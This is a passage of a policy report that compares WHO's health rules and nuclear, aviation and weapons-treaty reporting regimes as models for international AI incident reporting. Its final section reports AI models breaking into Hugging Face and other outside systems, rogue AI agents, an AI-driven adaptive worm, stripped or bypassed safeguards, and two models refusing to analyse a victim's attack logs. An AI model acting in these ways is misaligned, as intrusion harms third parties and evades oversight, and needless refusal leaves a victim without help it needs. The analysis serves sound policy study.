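Ebola tested the revised rules in countries with very weak health systems. Doctors in Guinea did not recognise the first cases, and about three months passed before a laboratory identified the virus. By then it was spreading towards Conakry, the capital. Guinea's government reported the outbreak once it had a diagnosis, and WHO published a notice on 23 March 2014.

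WHO took another four and a half months to declare a PHEIC. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients in the region, said in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General did not convene an Emergency Committee until 6 August, and declared the PHEIC two days later, when the affected countries had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June, and had worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies.

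In July 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reviewed WHO's performance. It found the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and concluded that WHO lacked both the capacity and the culture for a full emergency response. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond what WHO advised. A committee that reviewed the Regulations in 2016 blamed the failures more on governments and WHO not carrying out the rules than on the rules themselves.

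Later decisions suggest that the fear of bans also affects the people who decide whether to declare an emergency. During another Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC three times in 2018 and 2019. After the third meeting, its acting chair explained that a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead to restrictions that would hurt the country. The committee changed its advice in July 2019, after the virus had reached Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda. In July 2022 the committee on mpox split nine to six against a declaration, but the Director-General declared an emergency anyway. The definition of a PHEIC has no numerical threshold, so the decision depends heavily on how the people applying it judge the side effects of a declaration.

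### COVID-19 and the month after the alarm

Reporting went better in the opening weeks of COVID-19 than in those of SARS, but not as the rules intended. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission posted a notice about pneumonia cases with no known cause, and WHO's office in China found it online. WHO asked the government for verification on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, although the rules allow only 24 hours. The use of unofficial sources, one of the main additions to the rules in 2005, had worked within days.

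Verification worked less well. WHO depended on the Chinese government's account of how the virus spread, and the government did not confirm transmission between people until 20 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. The Director-General waited for it to meet again and declared one on 30 January, when 18 other countries had cases.

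Two official reviews reported in May 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It was harsher about the "lost month" of February 2020, when most governments waited to see what would happen. The panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments gave it neither power. The other review, by a committee set up under the Regulations, found most of the text sound but criticised governments for applying it only in part.

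Governments openly disregarded WHO's advice on travel. On 30 January WHO recommended no travel or trade restrictions, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* that WHO's information contributed to such measures. More states imposed border restrictions after WHO declared the emergency, and again after it used the word "pandemic" in March. Closing the border is an obvious reaction to a warning if governments face no consequences for ignoring the advice that comes with it.

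WHO's advice against border restrictions may also have been wrong. Ge cites research that found such restrictions effective in the early stage of an outbreak. Governments that closed their borders may therefore have had good reason to, but the closures harmed the countries that had reported. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant and the government promptly reported it. Within days, many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they were punishing the country for its good science.

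### Laboratories and self-graded tests

Some governments made rapid progress on the core capacities they were supposed to have by June 2012. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* reports that China's influenza network grew from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009, but that several countries in the region had not fully met the requirements by 2011. By the end of 2014, only 64 states had told WHO that they had all the core capacities.

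Countries' average scores appear to have improved. By 2014, the countries that reported had met 85% of the surveillance requirements on average, according to *Earlier Outbreak Detection*, but governments graded themselves and some did not answer. That same year, Ebola spread in Guinea for months before anyone identified it. In 2016, WHO introduced outside evaluations, which remain voluntary.

High preparedness scores have not predicted good responses. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking, rated the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness, and both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19. The index measured what countries had, such as laboratories and plans, but could not measure whether leaders would act on laboratory findings.

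Funding is also part of the problem at WHO. Ge notes that compulsory dues make up less than a fifth of WHO's budget, and that donors earmark 90% of their voluntary contributions. WHO can advise a poor country on how to respond to an outbreak much more easily than it can fund the response.

### What defenders of the rules can claim

The revision widened what governments report. By December 2011, WHO's secure website carried 24 events that the United States had reported, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half involved influenza, and the others included botulism, an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. The old list of cholera, plague and yellow fever covered none of these. The paper credits the rules with faster exchange of information and greater awareness of threats.

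The comparison between SARS and COVID-19 also suggests that the rules helped. In China, under the same ruling party, the gap between the first known case and WHO's first notice of the outbreak fell from about three months to about one. Technology explains some of that, and two outbreaks are a very small sample. Still, by 2020 a government that stayed silent knew that WHO could question it and publish information from other sources. The decision to let WHO use unofficial sources looks sound, since Mondor and colleagues found that such sources were the first to report 39% of outbreaks.

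These arguments are good ones about detection and, to a lesser degree, notification, but they don't extend to response, where the rules leave almost everything to governments. Both the 2016 and the 2021 reviews of the Regulations blamed poor implementation, but the text is partly at fault too. When governments repeatedly ignore a rule under pressure, as they have with the limits on travel bans, it probably requires something they won't do without a stronger reason. A system for AI based on this model would copy rules that are fairly good at revealing problems but have little influence over how governments respond.

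### The United States leaves

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments. Withdrawal takes a year's notice, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the government also rejected the 2024 amendments. The health secretary and the secretary of state said the changes could let WHO interfere with American decisions about health. Under the amended text, WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

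It is unsettled whether the United States still has to notify WHO of outbreaks. The Regulations can bind non-members, such as Liechtenstein and the Holy See, but those two chose to accept the rules as non-members, whereas the United States accepted them as a member. WHO has lost its largest funder and may receive less information from one of the world's best disease surveillance systems. Health Policy Watch reports that California, Illinois, New York State and New York City have joined WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. Membership lets them share information and expertise, but they cannot take on a national government's duties under the Regulations.

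An exit like this would do more damage to an AI regime. If a virus spreads from the United States, other countries can detect it when infected travellers arrive. But they would be much less likely to learn about a dangerous incident inside an American AI company if the American government chose not to tell them.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. It covers matters that the Regulations mostly do not cover, such as preventing outbreaks and distributing vaccines. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments cannot start signing until they agree on the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they originally planned to finish by May 2026.

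The annex is meant to reward countries that quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens by giving them fairer access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. A similar bargain, on a far smaller scale, seems to have raised meningitis reporting in the 1990s.

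The dispute is mostly about how firm each side's promise should be. When the eighth round of talks opened in September 2026, nearly all the regional groups that spoke brought up contracts, and developing countries wanted binding ones with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round also dealt with what a government must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens the system covers. It ended without consensus, though Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the positions as converging.

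After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Even if governments meet their May 2027 target, the annex will come more than seven years after the outbreak that prompted the agreement.

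## What do nuclear, aviation and weapons treaties show about reporting duties?

Outside health, governments have tried reporting rules for nuclear accidents, air crashes, and biological and chemical activities that could support weapons programs. Reports have been most reliable where others could find out what had happened from radiation detectors, wreckage or inspectors. Where a government controlled most of the evidence, it could often stay silent or leave things out.

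| | Nuclear accidents | Air accidents | Biological declarations | Chemical declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a state reports | An accident that may send harmful radiation over a border | Accidents and serious incidents, then the investigators' findings | Laboratories, biodefence work, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants | Weapons, listed chemicals and the plants that handle them |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | Notice with minimum delay, a first report in 30 days, a final one in 12 months | Yearly | Yearly, by fixed dates |
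| Who checks | Nobody by right | Other states with a link to the aircraft; auditors | Nobody | International inspectors |
| What follows a breach | Talks, perhaps a court case | Critical audit findings | Nothing | Possible loss of rights or referral to the United Nations |
| Record | Few real tests; one major release that no state declared | Final reports on 63% of accidents in 2019–2023 | For decades, fewer than half of members filed | 69 of 90 states with activities to declare filed on time for 2024 |

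### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

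The Centre for International Law's text of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a government to give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. This is a pre-harm trigger, a rule that requires a report before anyone has confirmed harm. The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and shipments of nuclear fuel. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but governments may voluntarily report accidents that fall outside it.

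The notice goes to the countries at risk and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The government must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and any protective measures. Each government keeps a contact point open at all hours, as under the health rules. The IAEA mainly passes the messages on, and the convention gives it no right to inspect a site or demand an answer from a government that keeps quiet. If two governments disagree about their duties, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but a state can opt out of this process when it joins the convention.

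The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. The health rules have 196 states, but the difference matters little because nearly every country that runs a nuclear power plant has joined the convention.

### Two later tests

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, causing the largest nuclear accident since Chernobyl. According to the IAEA (2011), its earthquake-monitoring centre warned that four nuclear plants might be damaged, and its emergency staff reached Japan's official contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake. They posted a first message for other governments 45 minutes later. Japan eventually sent more than 950 messages, and 37 other states shared radiation measurements.

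This was a good performance, but it was a limited test of the binding duty, because Japan supplied its information under Article 3, the voluntary clause. The earthquake was also impossible to hide, and the Japanese government wanted help. The IAEA did not audit the first reports. Its procedures define verification as confirming that a message is "clear, consistent and understood", and its first radiation-measuring team began work in Japan a week after the tsunami.

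A harder test came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* compiles 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout on surfaces. It points to a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex in Russia, and rules out a crashed satellite. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied any incident. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA felt unable to name a location unless the country of origin reported the facts. An international commission then examined the evidence, but its members could not agree on a conclusion, which ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

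No state ever declared the release. Whether that broke the convention is debatable, because the duty covers only releases that could matter for safety abroad, and the government responsible is the first to judge whether one does. The case still shows the limit of outside detection. Sensors in other countries showed that something serious had happened and roughly where, but nobody had the authority to investigate on site.

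Routine nuclear reporting also has gaps, though they are less worrying. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty, requires governments to submit safety reports for the other parties to review. It had 96 parties at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026) lists 13 parties that filed nothing for the latest round and 11 that filed late. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, but China, which runs dozens, filed late.

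### A common scale for severity

Once a government has reported an accident, other countries need to know how serious it is. Experts at the IAEA developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) for this purpose in 1989, according to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011). The scale runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider how much radiation reached people and the environment, how badly the barriers inside a plant failed, and whether safety systems broke down even though nothing escaped, so the scale also covers near misses.

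Most entries on the IAEA's public list are minor. They include a theft of medical isotopes during transport in Mexico on 7 November 2026, which the Mexican regulator posted three days later at Level 1, and a Level 2 event in the United States in July 2026, in which a worker exceeded the yearly radiation limit. A regulator can publish events like these without suggesting an emergency, but the health rules have no comparable lower level.

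The scale was less helpful at Fukushima. A week after the tsunami, Japan's regulator provisionally rated the core damage at Level 5, as Dalton (2011) reported for NucNet. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* counts eight separate ratings for different events at two plants. On 12 April the regulator replaced Level 5 with a single Level 7 for the accident at Daiichi, according to Dalton's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* (2011). Merrifield notes that the change heightened international concern, although most of the radiation had escaped in March. It also gave Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl, even though the regulator estimated the release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

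A shared scale gives officials and the public a useful common vocabulary, but an event's first rating may stay wrong for weeks. The highest level has no ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a very bad accident from a far worse one. And because each country's authorities rate their own events, the scale cannot make an unwilling government report one.

### Why air investigators do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs accident investigations. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's home country, and each may send a representative to take part. This gives several governments, often with different interests, first-hand knowledge of the evidence.

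According to IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, a country investigating an aircraft accident must send a preliminary report within 30 days to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. It must publish a final report as soon as possible. If the report isn't ready within 12 months, the country must issue a public update every year until it is.

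Aviation accident investigations are meant to prevent further accidents. IATA's *Impact of Delayed or Missing Final Investigation Reports on Flight Safety* explains that investigators try to establish what happened and why, without assigning blame or liability. Suppose a tired co-pilot set the wrong altitude and the captain failed to notice. If they expect investigators to pass what they say to a prosecutor, they will probably call a lawyer and say as little as possible. The airline may then never learn that its rosters leave crews exhausted, and another crew could make the same mistake. Annex 13 therefore keeps the safety investigation separate from court and disciplinary proceedings, and restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes.

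This does not give anyone immunity. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, search teams needed almost two years to find the wreckage, and the investigation lasted until 2012. The Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* credits the investigation with changes to aircraft parts, flight recorders and pilot training. In 2022, a French criminal court tried Air France and Airbus in a case separate from the investigation.

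Investigators also need to be independent of the organisations they may have to criticise. In *Driving Safety*, IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots, jointly complained that some investigation agencies report to a transport ministry or to the aviation regulator. A regulator that approved a faulty repair, for example, has an interest in how investigators report it.

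It is hard to measure how much the separation from blame contributes to safety, since nobody can count what frightened witnesses leave out. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but engines, navigation and training have also improved. Most people in aviation believe the separation helps, which is plausible, but this belief rests more on experience than on controlled evidence.

### Missing crash reports

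Governments are often late with the final report. IATA found that only 96 of 214 investigations of accidents in 2018–2022 had met the requirements, and only 31 reports had come out within a year. For 2019–2023, IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) gives a figure of 63% of 203 accidents. Some of that apparent improvement is because investigators had more time to finish. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* reports that ICAO also sees an improving trend.

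Accident reports go unfinished for mostly practical reasons. ICAO, which audits how well each country oversees aviation safety, has found that some lack the money, staff or expertise for a full investigation. BusinessDay reports that investigators had completed reports on only 19% of accidents in Africa. The trade bodies want poorer countries to share regional investigation agencies. According to the Oman Observer, politics can also be inferred as a factor in some cases, though no government gives it as a reason.

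These figures concern what happens after a crash is first reported, and they do not show that governments conceal crashes. Concealment is nearly impossible when an airliner and its passengers have disappeared, so aviation is weak evidence on whether governments would promptly report something they could hide. It is better evidence that a reporting system needs trained investigators after the first notice arrives, and that many governments will not pay for them.

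### Declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspectors, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members had already agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. According to a United Nations briefing in August 2025, the aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and review conferences have only "urged" or "called upon" governments to submit the information.

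The forms ask about high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. During the first three decades, fewer than half of the members filed in any year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues list low participation among the main weaknesses, along with doubts about the declarations' accuracy and completeness, little analysis of their contents, and restricted access. The United Nations makes a declaration public in its *CBM Report Submissions* only if the government that filed it agrees.

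The Soviet Union gave grounds for those doubts about accuracy. It filed declarations from 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed. Other governments could not have discovered the programme from the declarations.

In August 2025, an official said that participation was rising, especially among governments filing for the first time, according to CBW Events, which publishes reports on the convention's meetings. CBW Events also reports that members disagree about whether to build on this. Some governments see voluntary openness as a way to try out ideas for later verification, while others see it as a distraction from negotiating formal checks. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a working group whose mandate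 includes verification and possible legally binding measures. Progress is slow, and CBW Events reported that a dispute over procedure prevented any substantive discussion at the members' meeting in December 2025.

### Declarations with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes declarations compulsory and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while industry uses many of the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. States must also declare plants that made more than 200 tonnes of certain ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. A factory manager can apply that limit more easily than a word like "serious" in the health rules.

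| Declaration | Deadline | States with activities that filed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Past activities in 2024 | 90 days after the year ended | 69 of 90 |
| Plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 | 90 days before the year began | 21 of 24 |
| Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants in 2026 | 60 days before the year began | 35 of 37 |

These figures come from OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They slightly overstate compliance because they include only states that had filed by the end of March 2026, so a government that never filed a required declaration would not appear. Still, most of the late declarations for 2024 arrived within a few months, and states were most punctual with the two declarations about future work with scheduled chemicals.

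Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find on site. The OPCW has typically planned 241 inspections of industrial sites a year. A member can also request a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

Syria shows that inspectors can detect an incomplete declaration but may need a cooperative government to investigate it fully. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions in its account. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. The government still had not given a full account when it fell in December 2024, and inspectors gained much of the access they needed only after that. The OPCW has since obtained more evidence that the former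 government withheld information about the extent of its programme (OPCW, 2026). With the new authorities' help, its teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples from three of them. A sample taken at one of these locations in August 2025 had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

Inspection alone may not explain the difference between the biological and chemical records, because the two treaties have similar purposes but differ in many other ways. Chemical declarations are compulsory, and OPCW has staff who can follow up on missing ones. Tonnes of a chemical are also easier to declare than research that might have a military use. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the chemical treaty's system as a whole than for any single part of it.

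### What 224 studies of treaties found

Four regimes are a small sample. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of whether treaties in general achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. The main analysis pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

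The studies measured different outcomes, such as child labour, trade and pollution. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 would rarely arise by chance. The team then combined the results by policy area and compared treaties with different features.

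Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Within those five areas, the team examined the effects of complaints procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was linked to better results. Treaties that emerged from smaller groups of countries also tended to do better, though the evidence for this was only suggestive.

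This is only limited evidence against AI reporting rules, even though a duty to report is largely a transparency measure. The studies mostly measured whether a problem such as pollution or abuse had diminished. They did not measure whether a warning arrived within hours, and a warning system can work without making accidents rarer. Few of the studies covered security treaties, which are probably the most similar to an agreement on catastrophic AI risk. The Z-statistic is also a rough measure here, because a small effect can get a high score in a study with a lot of data.

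It is also hard to tell whether treaties change behaviour, because governments choose which ones to join, and those that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias is real but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do. The effect of penalties is hard to judge for the same reason. Governments may agree to penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case the penalties would not be the cause of their good behaviour.

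The team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it had the results, which counts in the review's favour. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines. But Poirier and Hoffman's examples are limited to financial sanctions and expulsion, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to publicity, the main pressure available under the health rules.

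### Which features are worth copying

The comparison most strongly supports relying on evidence that the reporting government does not control. Swedish detectors exposed the Chernobyl accident, and stations across Europe detected the ruthenium release. In health, unofficial sources were often the first to report outbreaks. The pattern appears in enough different fields to be fairly convincing.

The case for a right to inspect is moderately strong. OPCW's staff kept asking about Syria's missing weapons for more than a decade, whereas in 2017 no inspector could insist on visiting the Urals. Numerical triggers and fixed dates are easy to write into a treaty and probably help, but none of these cases isolates their effect. A severity scale is worth having because it makes communication clearer, but there is no sign that it makes a reluctant government report.

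Separating safety investigations from punishment is most useful for near misses and honest mistakes, where the people involved know things that nobody else does. It is much less useful when an organisation has deliberately hidden an event. Experience in aviation also suggests that poorer countries would need money or shared investigators to participate fully.

Penalties are the hardest feature to judge. The review by Hoffman and colleagues offers some statistical support for them, but Syria went on concealing after it lost its vote. Voluntary rules also have a weak record. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that most of the officials and other informants questioned in four rich countries saw no significant policy change after four years of a voluntary code on recruiting health workers. Stronger penalties might improve compliance, but they would also give governments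 a reason not to join. The nuclear notification convention, which has almost no penalties, took effect six months after Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union probably would not have signed a tougher one so quickly.

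## Is an AI incident enough like a disease outbreak for the model to carry over?

An AI incident is enough like a disease outbreak for most of the notification rules to carry over, but the two are much less alike in how they are found and contained. Mengesha gives three general reasons for caution, which matter more for some parts of a reporting system than for others. AI harms often lack the clear categories that outbreaks have, they may leave less time to respond, and the people who would have to cooperate don't have decades of shared practice.

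### Hospital wards and company logs

People with severe pneumonia go to hospital, where doctors can notice them and governments can require doctors to report the cases. But the first sign that an AI system has escaped its test environment is more likely to appear in a company's private records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) finds that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little outside validation.

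The developer may also fail to look for incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI did not find out for about a week. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. This reflects badly on company monitoring, but it also shows that a victim can expose an incident, much as a sick traveller can expose a hidden outbreak. Victims can do this for cyberattacks because they have a reason to investigate. If a model helps someone design a weapon, there may be no victim until much later.

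*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes the methods health agencies use to work with late and incomplete reports and tries them on self-driving car incidents. California makes a good test because companies must report collisions there, so researchers can compare those reports with press coverage. The 75 incidents in the press-based data had an average reporting delay of 170 days. Statistical models alone could not reliably show how the risk was changing, so the paper recommends that panels of experts interpret the figures. This is a reasonable way to track common accidents, but it would help less with catastrophic incidents, which are too rare to form a trend.

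Developers see even less of how open-weight models are used, because anyone can download the weights. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend to everyone in the supply chain who puts a model into use. This would be like a health ministry collecting reports from pharmacies and schools as well as hospitals. Extending reporting this way is feasible but involves many more organisations than the handful of frontier developers.

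### Establishing what happened

A laboratory can sequence a virus from a patient's sample and a laboratory in another country can check the result, but no comparable test can establish that AI caused an event. In their criteria, Gomez and colleagues first ask whether AI played a causal part, with levels of confidence for the answer, and discard the event if it did not. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a traceable chain of events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They were less reliable for psychological harm that builds up over many conversations, because nobody can say whether it would have happened without the AI. Most of the catastrophes this report covers would be sudden, so establishing the cause is less of a problem for them than for AI harms in general.

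Working out who is responsible may be harder. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Doctors can isolate patients before anyone knows where a virus came from, but a government that mistakes a runaway American system for a Chinese attack might retaliate. Researchers are still working on ways to trace a harmful model to its origin, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this work among the priorities for open-weight models.

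The health rules offer a good partial solution because they do not require a diagnosis. In the invented port city, the unknown cause was itself a reason to notify WHO. A government could report a serious event even if it only suspected that AI was involved, and the coordination body could pass the notice to another organisation if the suspicion proved wrong.

A notice from the country where the system came from could also settle who was to blame. Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose models had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed about ten days after the intrusion that the models were its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Both companies are American, and ten days of uncertainty between rival governments could be far more dangerous.

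### Is 24 hours too slow?

Under the health rules, officials have up to three days to assess an urgent report and notify WHO. The attack on Hugging Face was at its height for about three days, so a notice on that timetable could have arrived when the worst was over. Other attacks may leave even less time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes (summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

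A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much in the cases known so far, because the time limit starts only when somebody knows about the event. Anthropic, another American AI developer, discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. The typical outbreak in the study by Kluberg and colleagues also went unnoticed for weeks. For now, better monitoring would probably save more time than a one-hour reporting rule.

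Some warnings can wait months and still be useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. They performed about as well as the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) released four to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. If a developer finds a dangerous new skill in a closed model and tells other governments, those governments may therefore have a few months to prepare before anyone can download something similar. That time appears to be shrinking, since AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

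Ministries could not exchange messages fast enough to keep up with software that spreads in minutes, so the people involved would need to decide beforehand how to respond. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments record what they would do in particular scenarios, so that a public authority can find gaps and contradictions. These plans would save time deciding who does what, although a plan for the wrong scenario might save very little.

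### Copies that nobody can recall

Health officials can quarantine a ship or trace a patient's contacts because an infection is always in particular people or animals, but copies of an AI model can run on machines that no government knows about. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Licences give developers only weak control over how their models are used. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

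How much this matters depends on what freely available models can do. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models can power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to the next) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. An adaptive worm is harder to stop with any single defence than a traditional one, which follows a fixed script that defenders can learn to block, and no AI company could end the attack by closing an account.

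The researchers ran the worm in a sealed laboratory that simulated dozens of connected devices. The worm relied on known weaknesses, and building one still takes expertise, so the study falls well short of showing that a catastrophe is near. But its results mean that a response plan cannot depend on withdrawing the model, even when the model is far from the frontier.

AI incidents and disease outbreaks differ less here than they seem to, because quarantine often fails too, as it did with COVID-19. When officials cannot contain a virus, they try to protect people with vaccines and keep hospitals running. For a cyberattack, the equivalent is to fix software flaws and make essential services harder to disrupt. This takes preparation in every country, including those with no AI industry.

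Hardware gives governments some control over the largest models. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A government could try to deny computing power to someone running a dangerous copy in a data centre. But the Toronto team used smaller models, and AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from China, cost only about $46, so few governments could find every machine capable of such work.

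Open models can also help people respond to an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse its attack records, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model. A rule that removed open models from circulation, if that were possible, would have deprived the victim of a tool it needed.

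### Models as strategic assets

Unlike most outbreaks, AI can give a government an advantage it wants to keep. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes American policymakers taking comfort in estimates that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind, until a new Chinese model came much closer. A government that sees AI as a race has reasons to hide incidents beyond the fear of lost trade.

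Security concerns can restrict the sharing of information. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Officials who leave such details out of a letter to the developer are unlikely to volunteer them to a rival government.

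Governments have strategic interests in pathogens too. The Soviet Union developed them as weapons, and governments are still arguing over who should benefit when countries share samples. Nuclear technology is a closer comparison. Governments accepted a duty to report reactor accidents under a convention that leaves out nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty could make a similar exception for military systems. That exception would probably leave out more, though, because armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as hospitals and banks. Better drafting could narrow the exception but would not make rivals trust each other.

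### Where AI has the advantage

The health rules depend on surveillance in nearly every country, but an AI reporting system could cover most frontier development by starting with a few companies and two governments. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. If either government did not take part, the system would miss a large share of frontier development.

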